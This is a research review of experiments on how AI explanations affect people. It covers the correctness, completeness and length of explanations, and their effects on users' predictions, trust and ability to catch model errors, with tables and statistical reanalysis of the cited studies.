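In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to related questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and some of it may come from practice. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in an explanation. For example, one explanation compared mail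 carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

Studies in which other language models make the predictions have mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain themselves gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong and misled the stronger predictors.

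Plausibility and correctness can rise together across models, but trying to improve one can lower the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and more of their edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. But when the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits matched people's marks better and changed the answer less often. Nobody rated the edits, so overlap with these marks is only an indirect measure of plausibility.

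*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models to give explanations more consistent with their decisions. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of the explanations at an average of 2.92 out of 3 without this training and 2.88 with it. The ratings were already close to the maximum without the training, so they had little room to improve.

### Whether people do better with explanations they rate highly

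Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with a simulated AI that judged whether the food on a plate exceeded a certain share of fat. It was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. The 65 people who made decisions with explanations used both kinds:

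| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the lists, but when they used them they were much worse at overruling the AI's mistakes. A mistaken list could look quite convincing, whereas someone who sees photographs of sweet potato fries next to a plate of churros may notice that the AI has confused the two. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because the AI was wrong in only a quarter of cases and people did slightly better with the lists when it was right.

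The ratings were more informative about whether to give an explanation at all. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26), and they made correct decisions more often (74% against 68%). Ratings can therefore show that a feature is useful even when the version people rate highest is not the one that helps them most.

In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions. This time, 62% preferred the photographs, and accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, while people who made decisions could follow the AI without doing so. If so, ratings depend on the task people are doing, and a preference found in a prediction task may not hold when people make real decisions.

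Placebo explanations allow a more direct test, because a good measure of explanation quality should give them a low score. In the experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, 189 people practised choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After each practice answer, one group got an actionable explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group got a placebo, such as a statement that the best age would produce the most benefits, and a third got no explanation. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

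Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran a similar experiment earlier with chess puzzles (*Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, 2025). An actionable explanation might be that a move attacks two pieces at once, while a placebo would be just that the move is the most advantageous.

| Result on the test | None | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security: average error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
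| Chess: score for speed and few moves (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebos. The advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation wasn't significant for chess or for the error in years, but the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy in the Social Security test.

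Participants' ratings didn't distinguish actionable explanations from placebo ones. In the chess experiment, no rating differed significantly between groups, but only about 30 people per group answered the questionnaire, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The Social Security experiment tested for equality and found that satisfaction with the AI was the same for both kinds of explanation to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The data established neither a difference nor equality in satisfaction with the practice session or in how much the explanations seemed to help.

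Those last two ratings did correlate with individual performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). But they filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their errors and bonuses after each answer, so they may have given better ratings simply because they knew they had done well. People who rate explanations without taking such a test don't have this information.

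## Experiments that vary how correct an explanation is

Researchers can separate the effect of correctness from that of layout or style by giving people correct and incorrect explanations in the same format and comparing how they perform. Most such experiments compare correct explanations with clearly wrong ones. Baer and colleagues used four levels of correctness, which is closer to how functional scores work. Kulesza and colleagues had earlier used several levels, but they also varied completeness.

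### Correct explanations compared with wrong ones

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group got no help, one saw an AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation. The AI's answer was always right. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones described characteristics of a different style but still referred to things visible in the photograph. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone.

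| Help in the middle phase | Correct before | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

(The first column is calculated from the reported improvements.)

With help, people who saw correct explanations were 6.5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw incorrect ones, a significant difference of about half a standard deviation. The advice was always right, so every mistake in these groups meant that someone had rejected correct advice. The incorrect explanations therefore led to more under-reliance.

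People who saw incorrect explanations scored 1.9 points lower than the group that saw only the AI's answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw correct explanations scored 4.6 points higher than that group. So the experiment shows that incorrect explanations are worse than correct ones, but not that they are worse than no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues also expected wrong explanations to leave people less able to do the task alone afterwards. The abstract reports this effect, and Baer and colleagues repeat the claim, but the planned test did not support it. The group given correct explanations scored 9.2 points higher than the group given incorrect ones, but the difference was not significant, and the first group was already about 7 points ahead before anyone saw the AI. From the first phase to the last, the group with correct explanations improved by 13.7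 points and the other by 11.2. There is slightly better evidence that people picked up wrong ideas. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6 out of 100, which was significantly below the 62.4 of those who had seen only the AI's answers, but not significantly below the 60.0 of those who had seen correct explanations.

A smaller experiment with logic puzzles had already found a harmful effect. In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), 22 master's students in AI worked on 19 puzzles with a mock-up of ChatGPT that suggested answers. The mock-up gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, with a sound explanation for seven of them and a misleading one for the other six. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that didn't belong, and the right answer was "flowers". The misleading explanation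 was that the other words were colours, when the real reason was that they were all names of flowers.

The students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation. The standardised effect size was 0.51, which the paper classes as large. The common-language effect size was 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen student's accuracy with sound explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen student's accuracy with misleading ones about 79% of the time. The students' confidence did not differ significantly, so they may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

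However, the sound and misleading explanations came with different puzzles, which could account for some of the difference. Cabitza and colleagues reply that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make the true effect larger. That answers the objection about difficulty, but with only 13 puzzles, the two sets could still differ in other ways that matter, such as how easily a student can check a suggested answer. Cabitza and colleagues also report that weaker students suffered more from misleading explanations. This finding is less convincing because they identified weaker students by their accuracy, which the misleading explanations may have lowered.

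### When the AI is wrong

In the results so far, the AI's answer was right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) also tested wrong answers in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 136 people to identify twelve birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six, and three of the explanations in each set of six were correct. For about half of the participants, the explanation was a written description of the bird. The rest saw the three training photographs that the system found most similar. The researchers used a test beforehand to classify 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

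| Non-experts' final accuracy | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |

The paper reports no significance test for these differences. The 6-point gap for written descriptions is based on 168 decisions of each kind and could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gap for photographs is harder to attribute to chance, and it is consistent with another result. When non-experts were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points more often if the photographs were correct, which was a significant difference.

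Correct photographs did harm when the AI was wrong. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer in only 29% of cases when the photographs were correct, compared with 57% when the photographs were incorrect. Three photographs of the same species probably made the AI's mistake look well supported, whereas photographs of several species gave people a reason to doubt it. Written descriptions had no such effect. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decisions, found a similar pattern. Explanations with a lot of wrong information lowered performance when the AI was right, and correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

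Correct explanations can therefore make people follow the AI more often whether or not it is right, in which case their overall effect on decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Spitzer and colleagues tested correct explanations under the most favourable condition, with an AI that made no mistakes.

"Correct" also meant something different in the experiments with buildings, puzzles and birds than it does in functional scores. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the AI's answer or the facts of the case, rather than if it showed what had driven the model. The bird system, for example, selected photographs by comparing features extracted from the images, so photographs of three different species may accurately reflect the similarities it computed. Such an explanation could get a good correctness score, yet Morrison and colleagues counted it as incorrect. These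 experiments varied something closer to coherence, meaning agreement with what people know, than to correctness as functional scores define it.

### Faithful and random highlights

An older experiment, reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), did vary correctness in the stricter sense, using real classifiers. People judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answers. The three classifiers were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, the last because it had been trained on reversed labels. For each classifier, one group saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that most influenced the classifier, another saw four random words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

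They confirmed the difference in correctness with a functional score. When the classifiers received only the four faithful words, they gave the same answer as for the whole tweet in 97% to 100% of cases. With four random words, they did so in 72% to 77%. The analysis included 286 people, or about 32 per group, who rated their trust in the system:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
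|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. For the most accurate classifier, both faithful and random highlights lowered trust. For the classifier that was right 76% of the time, only random highlights did. Faithful highlights never raised trust compared with showing no highlights. Baer and colleagues cite later studies with mixed results. In some, even incorrect explanations increased trust, while in others, nonsensical or less correct ones reduced it.

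People's behaviour differed from their ratings. When the most accurate classifier made a mistake, people switched from a right judgement to its wrong one in 36% of cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. Each person had only about one opportunity to switch, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous. But the direction matches the bird experts' results, where better explanations also made the AI's mistakes harder to resist. A functional score would correctly rank the faithful highlights above the random ones, but this ranking would not identify the version that best protects people from errors.

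### Four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues tested whether a modest improvement in correctness is worth having, which developers can't learn from comparing right explanations with wrong ones. They built a task in which they could set correctness to any level and participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each item was a jagged line of 200 points, produced by a random walk in which each point lies slightly above or below the last. They added a peak or valley, 30 points wide, at a random position in each line. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B.

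The added peak or valley was hard to spot because the random walk produced others of similar size. A heatmap over the line showed where it was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the highlighted part of the line to work out what the AI was responding to.

Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by shifting them sideways. They used correctness levels of 100%, 85%, 70% and 55%. At the 85% level, 85% of the highlighted region covered the added feature and the rest covered an uninformative stretch next to it. The heatmaps had the same colours, smoothness and amount of noise at every level.

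Each of the 200 participants saw only one level of correctness. They predicted how the AI would classify 20 lines, seeing its answer after each prediction, and then another 20 lines without feedback. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy in the test | Standard deviation, in points | People who named the right pattern |
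|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons between these groups before collecting data and ran two tests on each. The first was the usual test of whether accuracy is lower with less correct heatmaps. The second was a non-inferiority test, which helps to distinguish a negligible loss from one that the study was too small to detect. It starts from the assumption that accuracy falls by at least some margin that would matter, here 10 percentage points. If the data contradict this, we can conclude that any loss is smaller than the margin.

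| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval | Significant loss? | Loss of 10 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | No | No |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Yes | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Yes | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Yes | No |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No | Yes |

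Baer and colleagues call the three significant losses "meaningful", by which they mean that accuracy fell and the loss could be 10 points or more. The estimated loss can still be smaller, such as the 8.1 points lost when explanation correctness drops from 85% to 70%.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because neither test gave a positive result. The standard error of the difference is

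√(23.7²/51 + 17.9²/51) ≈ 4.2 points

The tests require a distance of about 1.66 standard errors, or 6.9 points. The observed loss therefore had to be more than 6.9 points to count as significant, and less than 3.1 points (10 − 6.9) to rule out a loss of 10. It was 6.6 points, which meets neither condition, so the result does not show that heatmaps with 85% correctness are as good as fully correct ones. The best estimate is still a loss, nearly as large as the significant loss from 85% to 70%.

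The study was too small for this comparison because people's results varied more than expected. Baer and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points. If both groups had varied only that much, a loss of 6.6 points would have been significant.

### A threshold or a floor

Accuracy fell as explanation correctness dropped from 100% to 70%, but hardly changed as correctness dropped further to 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap make little difference.

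But accuracy may have stopped falling because it was already close to the level of guessing (a floor effect). The 70% group averaged 54.4%, so a drop to guessing would have lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points. The non-inferiority test ruled out a drop of 10 points, but accuracy could have fallen that far only if the 55% heatmaps had systematically pushed people towards the wrong class. The test would therefore probably have ruled out such a drop even if those heatmaps had been useless.

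The spread of the scores also suggests that most people in the 70% and 55% groups were probably guessing or doing little better. If everyone guessed on 20 lines, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 percentage points. The observed standard deviations were only slightly higher, at 13.1 in the 70% group and 12.5 in the 55% group.

A steady decline would produce similar results. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second. Another drop of about this size would have taken it to 47%, which is below chance, so we would expect it to level off near 50%.

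The difference matters when improving a poor explanation method. If there is a real threshold, raising correctness from 55% to 70% helps little until further improvements pass the threshold. If there is only a floor, the same increase might help a lot in an easier task, such as one with a taller hidden peak. The experiment can't show which is true because it has no version of the task in which people with the worst heatmaps did clearly better than chance.

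The experiment also can't show whether the worse heatmaps were useless or harmful, because every participant saw a heatmap. The worse ones may have contained too little usable information, or they may have drawn attention away from a feature that some people would have found without help. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these happened.

### How many people understood

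Few of the people who saw fully correct heatmaps scored near the group's average of 69%. Scores clustered near chance and well above it, and 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% right. The average would be 69% if, for example, those 23 averaged 92% and everyone else guessed. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Correctness therefore seems mainly to have changed how many people learned to predict the AI, rather than how well each person did. A drop of a few points in the average may mean that a few people gained nothing from the heatmaps, rather than that everyone made slightly more mistakes.

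People who learned to predict the AI often did so early. During training, the average accuracy of the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above chance from the seventh line on. The other three groups were never reliably above chance during training, though the 85% group was clearly above chance in the test. The training figures are running averages that include everyone's first guesses, so they are slow to show later learning.

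Unlike the previous results, participants' descriptions of the AI's pattern show no sign of a loss when correctness falls from 100% to 85%. Slightly more people named the right pattern at 85% than at 100% (17 against 14). The numbers are small, and the researchers had to classify short answers, in which a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. But only four people named the right pattern at 70%, a drop much too large to attribute to the small numbers or the classification.

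People who could predict the AI's answers could not always name the pattern it used, and vice versa. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted at least 80% of the answers, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Those 11 may have learned to respond to shapes without being able to describe them. At 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 80% of their predictions right. They may have understood the rule but been unable to apply it reliably, because the shifted heatmap sometimes made it unclear which peak or valley counted. If so, prediction accuracy understates how much some people knew about the AI.

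Participants' ratings of their own understanding were less sensitive to correctness than their predictions were. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40% and 37% at the two lowest levels of correctness, which is still high for groups that were mostly guessing.

When the heatmaps were 100% correct, participants' ratings of the explanations had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with their accuracy. At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero. For the 70% and 55% groups, this is partly a floor effect, because guessing alone would produce about three quarters of the variation in their scores, and ratings can't predict that variation. The 85% group is more informative because its members did differ in how well they predicted, yet most of their ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy. But with about 50 people per group, a true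 correlation of 0.2 could easily look like zero, so the contrast with the fully correct heatmaps is uncertain.

### What a small improvement is worth

Baer and colleagues could isolate the link between correctness and benefit to users because they did not use a real model, but this also makes their percentages hard to compare with the scores in papers on explanation methods. Even scores based on overlap give different numbers for the same heatmap. If the highlighted region is as wide as the feature and a share c of it covers the feature, intersection over union is c / (2 − c). Heatmaps that are 85%, 70% and 55% correct by Baer and colleagues' measure would therefore score 74%, 54% and 38%. The same formula would convert a threshold, but no general formula converts a threshold into a deletion score.

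Real methods also make different kinds of errors, and people might tolerate some kinds better than others, even if they lower the score equally. A heatmap shifted slightly to one side still draws the eye close to the right place, whereas one with errors scattered over the whole line may not. The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct heatmap never supported a mistake, unlike the photographs shown to the bird experts.

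These experiments support rejecting explanations that are clearly wrong, at least when the AI is usually right. They are much less helpful for choosing between two methods that are both fairly correct. Baer and colleagues think real methods could plausibly differ by as much as 85% and 100% correctness do. For that difference, their data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 15 points to a small gain. If the true loss is 6.6 points and people vary as much as they did in this experiment, a new one would need about 125 people per group, instead of 51, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

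## Experiments that vary how short or how complete an explanation is

Longer explanations made a house-price model harder to predict, but more complete ones helped people understand a recommendation system. This apparent conflict comes mostly from differences in what each experiment made longer.

### More and less complete explanations of a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and asked them after each song why the system had chosen it. The recommender first found the 15 users of the music service Last.fm whose tastes best matched a participant's favourite artists, and picked other artists those users often listened to. It then used the votes of 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

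The researchers varied the correctness, which they call soundness, of each song's explanation. The high level showed a sample of the real trees, the medium level showed one tree trained to imitate them, and the low level showed a tree with a single feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, they added or removed whole kinds of information, including the system's certainty and a diagram of the entire process, and they showed 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners.

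The researchers scored each participant's mental model, or beliefs about how the recommender works, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale.

| Correctness | Completeness | People | Mental-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest |
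| High | Low | 4 | Among the lowest |

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people with highly complete explanations named more features that the recommender used than the others did (5.5 against 4.3 on average), and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). They were also more likely to think that the explanations were worth the effort. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to be the best compromise. But the three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group whose explanations were high in completeness and low in correctness. One of them couldn't understand why the system kept coming back to loudness.

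The evidence for completeness is weaker than it looks. If the four versions had made no difference, there would still have been about a 12% chance that any one of the four groups took at least three of the top four places. The scores also count statements about how the recommender works, and only the highly complete versions included a diagram of that process. Participants who saw the diagram could get credit for repeating it, and none had to predict which songs the system would choose.

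The study also reports that people understood the choice of artists less well as the correctness of the explanations increased. But missing information could explain this result, because all the people given explanations with low correctness got high completeness, while half of those given high correctness got low completeness. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the complicated trees drew attention away from the diagram, because people given high correctness looked at it 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people given low correctness. However, half of the people given high correctness never received the diagram. If the average includes them, the others looked at it about 1.6 times on average.

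Kulesza and colleagues had tried three levels of correctness on a real recommender 13 years before Baer and colleagues described the link between correctness and understanding as largely untested, so that description needs a small qualification. But only the high and low levels can be compared at the same completeness, with four people in each group. The medium level differs from the others in both correctness and completeness, so the study can't show whether understanding rises steadily with correctness or has a threshold. Even the comparison of high with low is imperfect, because a tree with one feature also leaves out most of what the 100 trees do.

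Participants were poor judges of what the explanations left out. Every version listed all the recommender's inputs, yet every participant at some point assumed that the recommender also used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Their ratings of the explanations' accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, so people who noticed that an explanation was wrong tended to call it incomplete too.

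### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured more precisely how extra length hinders users. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, which nobody knew anything about beforehand. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables to any calm alien. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over any single answer.

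Participants did three tasks with the rules in front of them. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a suggested recommendation fitted the rules, or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right. The table shows how each kind of complexity affected response times and difficulty ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Change to the rules | Seconds, medicines | Seconds, meals | Difficulty, medicines | Difficulty, meals |
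|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 | +0.18 | +0.25 |
| Concepts written into the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.9 | +0.9 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

New concepts significantly slowed people in both settings, but repetition did not significantly slow them in either. More rules and longer recommendations significantly affected time in only one setting. The paper's text gives this as the meal setting, but the p-values in its results table indicate the medicine setting. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer.

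By these estimates, going from two rules to ten adds eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. According to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, an earlier report on the same experiments, people needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip rules that didn't apply to the alien.

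People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when repeated conditions were defined separately, although the researchers expected this to save time. For example, if several rules apply to aliens that are "calm or nodding", giving that condition a name makes each of those rules shorter. The version with names would therefore get a better compactness score if the score were based on the length of each rule, but a worse one if it were based on the number of lines, because each definition takes up a line.

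Each kind of complexity had a similar effect in all three tasks, but the tasks differed in difficulty. Questions about a changed fact took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people answered them correctly less often. Checking a suggestion took about 4 to 16 seconds longer than predicting. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the quicker prediction task to find out which kinds of complexity matter. That seems reasonable for tasks that people can solve from the rules alone, like these three, but it doesn't follow for tasks in which the rules may be wrong.

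### Few or many features, visible or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both situations. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, mostly with help from a model that added up weighted features. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the model's answer. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, described below, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same answer to the nearest $100,000.

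For each apartment, people guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to predict, and the eight-feature model with visible weights was the hardest, even compared with the models whose weights were hidden. Showing the weights therefore helped people predict the model when it had two features but made prediction harder when it had eight.

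Better prediction did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. But those who saw two features and their weights followed its answers no more closely than those who saw eight features without weights.

To test whether people could catch mistakes, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as it would for a large family home. People who saw the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who didn't, and the number of features made no clear difference. The two models' answers matched except on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which both overpriced by different amounts. On that apartment, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who used a model with hidden weights, and people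 with no model did best.

A second experiment repeated these results with prices typical of the whole United States. In the third, people estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's answer − first estimate|

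A value of 1 means adopting the model's answer, and 0 means ignoring it. The small visible model and the large hidden one had about the same influence by this measure too.

In the fourth experiment, people didn't have to guess the model's answer, and all the models had two features. Showing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting its mistakes. When a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

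### Why better prediction can come with worse error detection

A person can predict the model's answer with little more than a short list of weights, but to catch a mistake they have to compare that answer with the true price. That takes knowledge that isn't in the weights, such as that few buyers would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Chen and colleagues' framework makes the same distinction between a person's understanding of the model and their understanding of its errors.

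Predicting the model's answer wrongly can even help people estimate the price. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower answer than it gave. Suppose the apartment is worth $1.0 million and the model's answer is $1.6 million. Someone who sees the weights correctly predicts $1.6 million, while someone who doesn't predicts $1.2 million. If both then settle halfway between their prediction and the model's answer, the first person's estimate is $1.6 million and the second person's is $1.4 million, which is $200,000 closer to the true price.

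This tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or given is called anchoring. It can't be the whole explanation, because visible weights also did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people, so that they overlooked the strange layout. But two weights seem like too little information to overload someone. They may instead have drawn attention to the model's calculation and away from the apartment, which would also explain why a message about the layout helped.

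A functional score would not have predicted this harm. The two-feature display was short and described the model exactly, so it would have scored well on correctness, completeness and compactness.

### A simple model or a short explanation

In both the price experiments and the alien experiments, the model itself was simple. The rules in the alien experiments were the whole system, though Lage and colleagues call them "explanations" in the earlier report and "models" in the published paper. A shorter version in these experiments still contained everything people needed to predict the system correctly. But the music recommender stayed equally complex whatever its explanation contained, so a shorter explanation had to omit or misrepresent part of how the recommender worked.

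The results on length appear to conflict mostly because the longer explanations added different things. Six more features in the price model gave people more arithmetic but led to the same answers, whereas more information about the recommender gave people facts they could not otherwise have known.

The earlier example of a model that calculates 3a + 2b + c shows why the difference matters for compactness scores. Suppose all inputs are 1 and an explanation shows only that a has a weight of 3. A reader who relies on it will predict 3, but the model's output is 6. If the model were just 3a, the same explanation would be equally compact but would lead to the right prediction.

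Shortening a post-hoc explanation, like shortening the music recommender's explanations, doesn't simplify the model itself. So the finding that people can easily predict the output of a two-feature model is not good evidence for showing only the top two features of a complex one. Colin and colleagues kept the model fixed and found simpler heatmaps more useful in one task, but those heatmaps came from different methods, so their simplicity may not be why they were more useful.

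### Longer and shorter text explanations

Recent experiments mostly vary the length of text explanations, many of them written by language models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used the older models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In the main test of length, 179 people each judged how likely 40 of a model's answers were to be right. For each question, they saw a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure" (about nine words). Different people saw the same question with different lengths, so question difficulty can't explain the results.

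Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. The models' internal confidence reached about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so the longer text left out useful information. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched this internal confidence, people distinguished right from wrong answers better, but their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

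This resembles the result for apartment prices, where showing people more of the model did not help them catch its mistakes. It also fits the argument in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) that longer explanations may be more convincing, all else being equal. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations increased trust and over-reliance.

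The effect of length on persuasion may level off quickly. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, had people choose routes with the help of AI explanations in Japanese. People accepted the AI's recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000. They place the threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. Length had no effect on ratings of trust. The choice of route was a matter of preference, so higher acceptance doesn't mean that people chose better.

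A newer experiment suggests that a medium length helps people spot errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged whether GPT-5 had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers so that they were wrong, but left the reasoning intact. The table shows the estimated probability that people judged an answer correctly:

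| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Right | 72% | 81% | 80% |

Kulesza and colleagues had found no such advantage for a medium level of detail. The new result is weak evidence for that advantage, because the researchers sorted the answers by word count afterwards instead of writing each one at several lengths. Each length group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so the medium ones may just have contained more obvious errors. The finding that people accepted most of the short and long wrong answers is less doubtful, at least for these questions.

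Even a model's full written reasoning may not help people understand how it reached an answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which steps in such texts depended on which others. They got 29% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They spent an average of 52 seconds per question, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The study didn't compare shorter texts with longer ones, but it gives little reason to assume a more complete text would improve understanding.

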